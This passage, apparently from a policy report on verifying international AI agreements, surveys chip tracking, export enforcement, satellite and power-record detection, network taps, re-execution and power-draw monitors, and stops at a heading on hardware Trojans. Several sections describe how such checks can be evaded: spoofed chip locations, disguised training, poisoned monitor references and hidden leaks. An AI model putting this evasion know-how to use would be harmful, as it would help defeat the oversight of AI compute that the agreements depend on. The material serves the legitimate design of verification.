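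More servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. But cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so the method is better at identifying a region than a building. A late reply shows very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Knowing that a chip is somewhere near Singapore may be enough to enforce a ban on exports to China. An agreement that allows chips only in certain data centers would need a more precise method.

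Some governments may welcome this vagueness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites as advantages that a chip might reveal only its general location and that nobody would have to enter the data center. Buyers may still fear that a location-reporting feature can also do other things.

The server measures the distance to whatever signed the reply, and it assumes that this was the chip because only the chip should have the private key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be where it wasn't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem and concludes that chips probably need better protection before states can rely on the method. New chips could have the feature built in, while older ones would need a second processor next to them. Even a genuine reply doesn't show who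 is renting the chip, which is what the new US rule on remote access concerns.

Companies already use a simpler form of location checking. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia also inspects customers' sites to check that its products are still where they are allowed to be. These checks may deter smugglers, but a foreign government relying on them would have to trust an American company's software and inspectors.

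### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to making chip tracking a legal requirement. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July the act was one of three chip measures being added to the annual defense bill, a move that Beijing denounced. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for the chip bills in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

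A US defense bill would add new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). A senior House Republican released the text on December 8, when the House had not yet voted on the bill but could do so within days. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act as one of three measures included in the bill.

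*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the March version. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them, as far as this is practicable. The department could choose a software, hardware or physical measure, and one would be enough. Location signals would qualify, as would "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

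These options differ greatly in strength. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice, so an owner might know when to expect them. The objection is sound, because a random sample is informative only if the owner cannot predict when and where inspectors will check. Another option, having companies attest to where their chips are, adds little to the paperwork that smugglers have already falsified. Congress may have changed these terms in the December text.

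The industry disputes whether tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could meet the requirements, though he admits that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use location software makes his account more believable. But a system that catches careless resellers could still fail against a government with a well-equipped laboratory, and nobody has published a test against that kind of opponent.

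Even a strict version of the act would cover only chips exported from the United States or moved within or between foreign countries. Washington would learn something about American chips in Malaysia, but Beijing would learn nothing about the chips in Texas. An agreement between the two would therefore need a registry that included both countries' domestic chips.

### Checks by the US export bureau

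The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already sends officials to foreign buyers to check that the buyers are genuine and that the goods are at the location stated in the license. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes these end-use checks as a critical element of the bureau's work. They are the closest thing the United States has to a chip inspection service, but they are spread across all products under US export control.

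Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for the 2026 fiscal year, with 25 officials stationed overseas. If each of those 25 visited one site a week, they would make about 1,250 visits a year, which would have to cover all controlled goods in all countries.

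| BIS enforcement | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The request for the whole bureau is $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*. The overseas staff is small, though an agency head asking for money has a reason to stress shortages. It was even smaller a year earlier. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, when the bureau wanted 30. Kessler believes enforcement should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would little more than double the number of positions.

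More money might not be enough. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that BIS funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, while funded positions rose from 403 to 585. The bureau had no long-term workforce plan and estimated its staffing needs one budget at a time. Inspecting chips under an international agreement would take years of recruitment and technical training, which is hard to plan one year at a time.

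### Chips already in the world

Epoch AI maintains two public datasets relevant to the existing stock of AI chips. One catalogs large data centers, which Epoch's researchers find through public sources and then confirm with permits, company documents and satellite images. The other estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use both to ask how much of the stock outsiders can already trace.

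Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in total, about 3 million, or 15%, are at the cataloged sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them, so for at least 12.5 million chips the owner is known but the building isn't in the catalog. This gap isn't evidence of secrecy, because Epoch AI set out to catalog only very large sites, and a company may spread its chips over dozens of ordinary data centers.

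The remaining 4.5 million chips have no named company in the data. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners, both smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

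The bound is weaker than it looks, partly because the reduction from 4.5 million to about a million is a judgement rather than a count. More importantly, a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. A large company whose purchases are fully documented could have some of its chips in a building it has never declared, and none of those chips would be among the 4.5 million. A sales record also doesn't show that the first buyer still has the chip. The figure is more informative about obscure buyers than about a government or company known to own chips.

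An agreement would change this by requiring known owners to show inspectors all their chips. If a company had bought 400,000 chips and could show inspectors only 350,000, the shortfall would be evidence against it. Ownership data are most useful as an independent total to check declarations against. Plan A relies on declarations and inspections because public data alone account for far less than its figure of 98.5% of China's chips.

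A million unaccounted chips would be far more than a large training run needs. There is no evidence that anyone has gathered that many in a secret place, and the most likely explanation for most of them is that small companies don't publish what they buy. But a verifier would have to confirm this for each owner.

If inspectors track every new chip from the day an agreement starts, the untraced stock can't grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors then have to find hidden sites only once, at the beginning. The untraced chips would also make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as new chips came into use. But they would remain dangerous for as long as they worked, and better algorithms could make them more dangerous.

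### Satellites and power records

A verifier that doesn't trust the ownership records can look for data centers in satellite images. They are recognizable mainly by their cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. At that scale, operators generally use arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are very unusual on such a small building. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

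Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. The evidence for this is thin. A classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. This shows that satellites can detect sites above 10 megawatts, but four misses by one program are too few to establish the smallest size they can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort or a state's own intelligence services might reveal smaller sites.

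Still, there are good physical reasons to expect a decline. The table gives their description of each size and how long a site of that size would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft treaty's limit on training runs, if its chips ran at a third of an H100's full speed.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large, and unusual for the size of the building | 3.5 days |
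| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to that of hospitals and hotels | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Similar to that of ordinary commercial buildings | Nearly a year |

The smaller the site, the more ordinary its cooling looks and the more buildings resemble it. Drones and aircraft produce sharper images, but they too show only the outside, and a country can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data center's power use is high and steady, while demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and these would have to be distinguished from millions of mid-size commercial customers with comparable loads. Even a large, steady load may belong to a smelter, a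 paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Power companies hold the records, so a verifier needs the cooperation of the country it is checking or some other way to see them.

A verifier who finds a 10-megawatt data center by either method still has to learn whether it holds AI chips. These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site of 10,000 could exceed the MIRI limit in less than a week.

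For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than trying to spot secret data centers. It adds that new distributed training methods could let several data centers work as one, so a building's size is becoming a less reliable guide to the size of a training run. Verifying the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would depend almost entirely on chip records and people, because satellites could not find such a small group of chips.

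### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal what a site is for, which images and meters can't. A technician who works in an undeclared data center knows its address and perhaps its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective across a wide range of claims and notes that they have strong precedents. Those precedents come from other fields, and no international AI agreement has yet tested such a program.

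A whistleblower program needs an insider who realizes that the work is forbidden, has a safe way to report it and believes the promise of protection. The last condition is hard to meet when the violator is the insider's own government. A law that protects employees from their company does little for someone the state could prosecute for treason, so a credible program might have to offer the whole family residence abroad. Rewards would bring in more reports, including false ones, and the verifier would need enough inspectors to follow them up. Small sites are also a problem for whistleblower programs, because they employ fewer people who might report a violation.

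A verifier can interview staff without waiting for anyone to come forward. It can ask a purchasing manager where a shipment went, ask the engineer who installed the chips the same question, and compare both answers with the registry. Interviews are especially useful for innocent discrepancies, which a short conversation may clear up. But the inspected state decides whether its staff may speak freely and in private, and the verifier has to know whom to ask. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also monitor where AI researchers work, so that a verifier would notice if a group left their jobs for no obvious reason. Many researchers would probably see that as an intrusion, even if they supported the agreement.

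Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and follow payments without the other side's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that agencies may have capabilities that open research does not reflect, so public estimates of what can stay hidden might be too pessimistic. But a government that wants to act on its intelligence may be unable to show the evidence without exposing the source. Other parties to the agreement, most of which have no comparable agencies, then have to take its word. They have reason to hesitate, since in 2003 the United States and Britain went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

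Several weak detection methods can add up to a fairly strong one. If a whistleblower program, a satellite search and an intelligence service each independently had a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, at least one would find it about 66% of the time. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because they all depend on the size of the site. A data center with 100,000 chips needs a big power supply, a large staff and many deliveries, each of which a different method could detect. A site with 100 chips needs little of each, so if one method misses it, the others probably will too.

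## Can a verifier tell what declared chips are computing?

Inspectors can count every chip in a data center without learning what the chips are computing. A rack training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. To tell the two apart, a verifier can collect evidence from the chips themselves, the cables that connect them to the outside world, or the electricity they draw. The verifier can also check the owner's records by rerunning some of the computations.

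These methods differ in how much they reveal. Network traffic contains customers' conversations and sometimes model weights, while a recording of electric current contains neither. A verifier can learn more from the more revealing methods, but the data they collect needs more protection against theft.

### Logs kept by the chip

The most direct record would be the hashed snapshots of weights that Shavit proposed storing on the chip. An inspector would read the hashes from a random sample of chips. The owner would then have to account for them by producing the matching weight snapshots from a training run, along with the data and code that led from one snapshot to the next. The verifier could repeat short stretches of the run to check that the data and code produce those weights.

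The closest thing on the market is confidential computing, which the H100's protected area provides. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, by the research organization FAR.AI, the technology can prove that nobody has tampered with the code, that the chip has loaded the expected model and that both are running in an encrypted environment. However, the proof is only as trustworthy as the companies that design and make the chip and manage its keys. FAR.AI also identifies physical attacks as a weakness, so the chips would need enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it.

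Confidential computing is typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. An agreement would mainly cover those models. Future chips could do better, but they would take years to arrive, and the millions of chips already in data centers would still lack the new functions. Much recent work therefore looks for evidence outside the chip.

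### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The simplest tap for an optical cable is a splitter, made by fusing the cores of two glass fibers so that some of the light continues down each fiber. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also led the paper on hashing a data center's traffic, has designed a verification system around such taps. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes the equipment, which technicians could add to existing data centers.

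Cankaya would divide a data center into pods of a few hundred chips and tap the link between each pod and the outside. Chips inside a pod exchange intermediate results at speeds that are expensive to record, but during inference the most informative traffic on the outer link is text, which takes up little space. A thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes. The weights of a leading model contain as much data as hundreds of millions of such answers, so moving a new model out of a pod would be conspicuous.

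The verifier would receive only hashes of this traffic, and the hashes are useful only if nothing bypasses the tap. Guards would have to watch the perimeter, and inspectors would have to check the cabling and install sensors for suspicious radio and acoustic signals. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but short texts could still get through.

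Cost will also affect whether anyone accepts such a system. Cankaya expects the equipment will have to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

### One request, from capture to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. The request enters a pod through its outer link, and the model's summary leaves through the same link. The link also carries other customers' requests, files bound for the chips and engineers' login sessions. The tap groups the packets and hashes each group, with no information about where one request ends and another begins.

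The hashes leave on a fiber that splits in two, so the owner and the verifier receive the same ones. Each side records its own arrival times, because a timestamp written by the tap could conceal other information. The owner also calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap is sending nothing else. The owner stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes covers. For example, one entry might match certain hashes to the answer to a particular request.

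Nothing more happens to most requests. Later, the verifier draws a random sample of hashes, and one of them covers the contract summary. The verifier sends its choice over a one-way link into a closed room at the data center, where the computers connect to the outside only through a few monitored links. The owner must then supply the traffic that matches the hash and the details needed to repeat the computation.

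The computers in the room reassemble the request and the summary from the packets and check both against the hashes and the manifest. Then they rerun the request on the model the owner declared. The machine that reruns it receives the contract and the customer's instructions but not the original summary, so it can't copy it. A separate, simpler device compares the new summary with the original.

A match shows that the declared model produced the summary. To decide whether the work was allowed, the computers then check whether it was inference or training, whether the model is on an approved list and whether the customer was using it for something forbidden. The last check takes judgement, and Cankaya suggests using AI "inspector agents" for it. Hausenloy and Li have built an early one from Anthropic's model Claude. In a demonstration, it used data on power, memory and temperature to tell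 training from inference.

Each side has its own computers in the room because neither would trust the other's, and both sets must produce the same verdict before any result leaves. The verifier never reads the contract, and if everything is in order, the result might contain only the hashes that the verifier chose.

The check can also fail in three ways:

- The owner can't produce the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match the hash. The owner has then failed outright.
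- The new run gives a different answer. The owner may have described the computation falsely, or the equipment may have a fault.
- The two sides' computers disagree. No verdict leaves the room, and the disagreement becomes a matter for investigation.

Cankaya's draft does not specify how an investigation would work.

The system records every computation because Cankaya expects totals to be too crude. A verifier could know how many FLOP went into a model, or what share of a data center's work was training, and still not know whether an approved model was being used for a banned purpose. The verifier can also rescreen stored traffic if better software appears, so a cheater would have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet.

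Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer might eventually make the closed room unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) discusses such proofs.

### Why the same computation can give different answers

Re-execution assumes that the same model will give the same answer to the same request, but the answers often differ slightly. Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result.

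A computer that keeps only four digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order, and both are correct by its own rules. If it adds 1,000 and 0.4 first, it gets 1,000.4, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

AI chips keep more digits, but they add up a great many numbers to produce each word. The order in which they add them depends on the type of chip, the software, how the owner has divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips are handling at once. The resulting rounding differences are usually too small to matter. When two possible next words are nearly tied, however, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too, so an honest owner could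 fail the check.

One remedy is to record the conditions, which Cankaya lists as the chip type, the exact weights, the division of the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests that the chips process together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and the owner can log it as a single number. With this information, a different kind of computer can reproduce the original order of additions and get exactly the same result. Cankaya demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, using software not built for speed.

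Another approach is to tolerate small differences and test statistically whether the declared model could have produced the answer. A method called DiFR does this efficiently because it processes the finished answer all at once instead of generating it again word by word. However, an owner might hide data in the tolerated differences. Exact replay prevents this but requires more bookkeeping.

A commenter on Cankaya's draft called exact replay a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare", because one unpredictable software component can break it and any update may break it without warning. The commenter also feared that companies would move serious work to unmonitored chips to avoid the burden. Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the inference code for DeepSeek's V4 model does so even when the batch size changes. The commenter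 accepted this for inference but not for training.

Even slow replay would need little computing power, because the verifier repeats only a sample. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles about 17 billion requests a day, or roughly one GPU-second per request. If replay took a thousand times as long as the original, checking 10,000 requests a day would occupy about 120 GPUs, or 0.06% of the fleet.

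If a day passed with no mismatches, the verifier could then be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of the requests were false. If all requests take about the same amount of computing, 0.03% of them is the work of 60 GPUs. Sixty H100s running at a third of full speed would need more than a year and a half to reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### Work that leaves no record

Re-execution can show that the declared work is genuine, but the same chips might also have done other work. This is Baker and colleagues' third question, whether the declarations account for all use of a known data center.

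A verifier that has repeated a sample of the declared jobs can estimate how much computing and memory each job takes. It can then add up the estimates for all the declared jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. A large shortfall would need an explanation, although an honest data center also has idle periods.

A verifier can also check memory, because an undeclared job has to keep its data somewhere. The verifier can fill a machine's memory with random numbers, which don't compress, then ask for a few of them back within a short deadline. A machine that has kept something else in its memory won't have room for all the numbers, and fetching the missing ones from another machine takes measurably longer. Filling the memory also erases whatever was there before.

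*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes using this erasure to block training. It argues that wiping memory every few minutes would destroy a partly trained model before anyone could move it elsewhere, and that this alone would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible.

The technology is a long way from wiping memory every few minutes. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its built-in solid-state drives would take hours. An initial experiment by the engineering firm Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping the drives outside the rack might avoid most of the problem, but the verifier would then have to monitor the traffic to and from them.

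### Reading the power supply

The electric current a chip draws depends on what it is computing. Reading a customer's prompt keeps the processor busy, while writing the answer depends mainly on the speed of the memory, so the two draw current differently. Training produces another pattern, partly because the chip regularly updates the model's weights. A sensor around the power cable can detect these patterns without access to any of the data.

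Most studies have trained a program to distinguish permitted from forbidden work using labeled recordings of both. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 17 models during training and inference, along with 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program recognized training with 97% accuracy on families of models that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, using readings from sensors inside the chips.

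Both teams also tried disguised training. Their programs caught most of it, but detection fell to 43% in one of Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48% and 88% in one of Gargiulo and Kulp's, both of which used disguises the programs had not been trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% with a second test that looks for individual weight updates.

A verifier can't anticipate every disguise, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a program that flagged anything that didn't look like permitted work. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 for 23.4 hours while it was idle, running inference or training, and some of the training runs were disguised. The program learned only from recordings of the permitted work, which consisted of idling, reading prompts and writing answers. It then scored each five-second stretch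 of current by how much it differed from those recordings.

It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained prohibited training, disguised or not. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive stretches. On the test day, the recordings of declared inference contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor had rarely flagged the permitted work between episodes.

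The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised no false alarms in the remaining half hour of inference, but so short a test is statistically compatible with a rate of about six false alarms an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour.

The method depends heavily on the reference, the recordings from which the program learns what is permitted. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. It makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

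A corrupt reference can make the monitor fail without the verifier noticing. The monitor uses some of the recordings to learn the patterns of permitted work and others to set how unusual a pattern must be to count as suspicious. If unfamiliar work gets into the second group, that threshold rises. In one test, Kimpson included idling in the second group but not the first, and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on the declared work. An owner can cause the same failure by training a model while the verifier is making the reference.

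Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and later test the monitor with real training. This test identified the monitor that had missed every episode, which flagged only 0.17% of openly conducted training, while the working monitor flagged 100%. The test has to include difficult examples, because a monitor can recognize ordinary training and still miss training that looks more like inference. The recording should also cover several days. In a small side experiment, a monitor using a reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

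An alarm shows only that the GPU did something its owner hadn't declared. The monitor also reacted to calculations unrelated to AI and to training whose results the GPU discarded.

An agreement would need broader evidence than Kimpson's experiment, which used one GPU and one model with 168 million weights and did not test disguises that adapt to the monitor. Even in this test, the scores of permitted and forbidden work overlapped slightly. A real data center may run dozens of models under changing demand. The reference would need recordings of every kind of declared work, and nobody knows how fast the number of recordings would grow.

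Power readings may be most useful when combined with re-execution. A verifier that has rerun the declared jobs knows how much power they should take and can look for a surplus. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in another 2026 study that this sharply reduces the amount of hidden computing that could be consistent with the readings. They have also detected hidden training from the power use of a whole data center, though only in simulation.

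### Reports on how companies use their compute

Some researchers want to start with audited company reports, because these need no new equipment. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among research, safety work and customers. Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A.

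Dean and Larsen (2026) explain in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how companies could prepare these disclosures. A company would log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. The entry for a research job would also identify the code, the data and any further jobs it started. The entry for a customer's request would record the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on that text. It would also include the conversation itself unless the customer has an agreement that forbids storage.

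The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and employees would sort the jobs by whether each one helps make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen count any job that helps at all as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the category is hard to define.

The result might look like the first column of figures below. The second column shows the same company after it shifts most of its research compute to other purposes.

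| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Research that increases capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Companies could publish such a table every two weeks, along with their methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects they had classed as harmless to the slowdown. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first make these reports under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, then move them as soon as possible into filings where false statements carry real liability, such as financial disclosures.

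According to Lifland, an auditor would have to check that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. Lifland considers both checks necessary even for rules that don't mention compute. For example, if a company has promised to wait before using a new model internally, the auditor has to know that none of the company's chips are running that model.

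Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the commitment. If the figure means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, which would weaken a slowdown but not defeat it. A ban on large training runs would need much better accounting, because 6% of a million H100s is 60,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours at a third of full speed.

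The disclosures are also based on the company's own records. An auditor backed by American law can demand more records and interview employees, and executives who lie can face legal consequences. China would have no such power over an American company, so it would probably want evidence from equipment it had helped install.

### What builders have tested

Most of these methods have some working parts, but nobody has combined them into a system that two rival states could use.

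| Method | Built or tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip logs | Attestation of software and models on commercial chips | Logs of training runs for use by inspectors |
| Network taps | Commercial taps in other industries | Hashing taps for AI data centers that both sides check |
| Re-execution | Exact replay of inference on a small model | The closed room with each side's computers |
| Memory checks | Early wiping experiments | Routine checks of working AI data centers |
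| Power sensors | Recordings from single GPUs | Monitoring of large clusters with many models |
| Compute disclosures | None | The complete reporting and auditing scheme |

Network taps have the longest commercial record. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and about 100 US telecommunications providers have lawful-interception equipment that connects through taps or similar ports. These examples show that taps can run reliably on busy networks. They provide less evidence about security, since a stock exchange isn't trying to hide its traffic from its own taps.

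Amodo Design is building and testing several of the missing parts. Besides running the memory experiments, it is studying whether passive splitters work on the fastest cables inside AI data centers, which will help determine whether taps can cover training as well as inference. Amodo also hosts the GPUs used in two power studies, one by Kimpson and one by Gargiulo and Kulp, so two of the main results on current sensing come from very similar equipment. Tests on other chips in other buildings would make these results more convincing.

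Other components exist only in early versions. For instance, Cankaya's design needs a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and the most advanced version so far is a reprogrammed commercial switch. A treaty would probably require purpose-built hardware that is harder to tamper with. No complete system exists yet, so no team has tried to run undeclared work on one without being detected.

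### Inference first, or training too?

With few engineers and little time, developers of these methods have to choose what to build first. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) sees growing interest in building inference verification before training verification. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, and it could support a worldwide pause on training. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. It is more demanding, but it would let some training continue. The verification plan for *AI 2040* puts inference verification first.

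The technical case for starting with inference is strong. Each request is a small, separate piece of work that a verifier can repeat in about a GPU-second if replay is efficient. In a training run, every step depends on all the steps before it. If a run of 10^25 FLOP had 100,000 equal steps, repeating one would take an H100 about three and a half days at a third of full speed, and the verifier would first need a snapshot of the weights from just before that step. Training also spreads over far more chips than inference, so the taps would have to surround a whole cluster or record the very fast traffic inside it.

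Stored snapshots would let a verifier begin in the middle of a training run, as Shavit proposed, so the commenter who doubted exact replay goes too far in thinking that these dependencies rule out spot checks that need little compute. But nobody has shown that starting from snapshots works at the scale of the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang conclude that no technical method for verifying training exists, so current rules based on training compute depend on what companies report about themselves.

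Lui doesn't dispute that inference checks are useful, but warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into them. If states can verify only inference, the only limit on training they can enforce with these tools is a ban. Governments that want to allow some training would have to trust each other or give up on the agreement. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, would permit medium-sized training runs under monitoring, which requires some way to check training.

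The line between training and inference is also not always clear. Developers use inference to produce training material, for instance when a model attempts thousands of problems and then learns from its successes. Dean and Larsen count these attempts as internal inference. A data center could therefore pass every inference check while producing training material for a secret site, unless the verifier also controlled what happened to the output.

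Cankaya would verify inference first and rely on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. An audit may show what a model can do, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a FLOP limit, because the weights show how large a model is but not how long it trained.

A pause might give governments about two years to develop better verification. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments could need about a year to install memory wipes and similar barriers. Its author guesses that developers would then need at least another year to invent training methods that work around them. This assumes that AI systems don't rapidly speed up the research, but fear that they will is one of the main reasons for wanting a pause.

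None of the technical tools is ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that the centers stayed off. Working inference checks would let the centers serve customers again, but training could not resume until there was a way to verify it.

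## Could delivered chips serve a purpose the supplier has not declared?

A chip's owner might use it for forbidden work, but the supplier could also cheat, by building in a function that it doesn't mention to the buyer. Specialists call a malicious alteration of a chip a hardware Trojan. This matters whenever one side of an agreement delivers chips to the other, or a verifier relies on information from the chips themselves.

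### What a hidden function could do

A hidden function could copy data out of the chip, including model weights or customers' conversations. It could reveal where the chip is, or let the supplier switch it off. It could also slow the chip down, which the buyer might mistake for a fault.

A chip's false report about itself may deceive someone other than the buyer. Suppose China wanted to check an American promise by reading attestations from chips in American data centers. American companies would own the chips and would have designed most of them. Baker and colleagues plan for the case in which a government gets the designer, the factory, the data center operator and its customers to work together against the verifier. Many of the computer security experts they interviewed said this scenario is far from the threats they normally consider. Much research on hardware security assumes that only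 the factory is dishonest.

Someone could alter a chip at any of four stages. One involves firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and controls its basic operation.

| Stage | Who has the opportunity | What a check could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The company that designs the chip | The design with what the company says the chip does |
| Manufacture | The factory | The finished chip with the design |
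| Firmware | Whoever can approve updates | The installed version with a published one |
| Transit | Anyone who handles the shipment | The equipment that arrives with what the seller sent |

An alteration to the design is the hardest kind for a buyer to find, because every chip will match the altered design. The buyer would have to obtain the design, which companies guard closely, and understand it well enough to notice a function that doesn't belong.

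Firmware poses a different problem because it takes part in its own measurement. When a chip reports which firmware it is running, a malicious version might falsify the report. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to open sample chips and scan the memory that holds the first piece of firmware. Manufacturers often make that piece permanent, so no update can fix a flaw in it.

### The Crypto AG precedent

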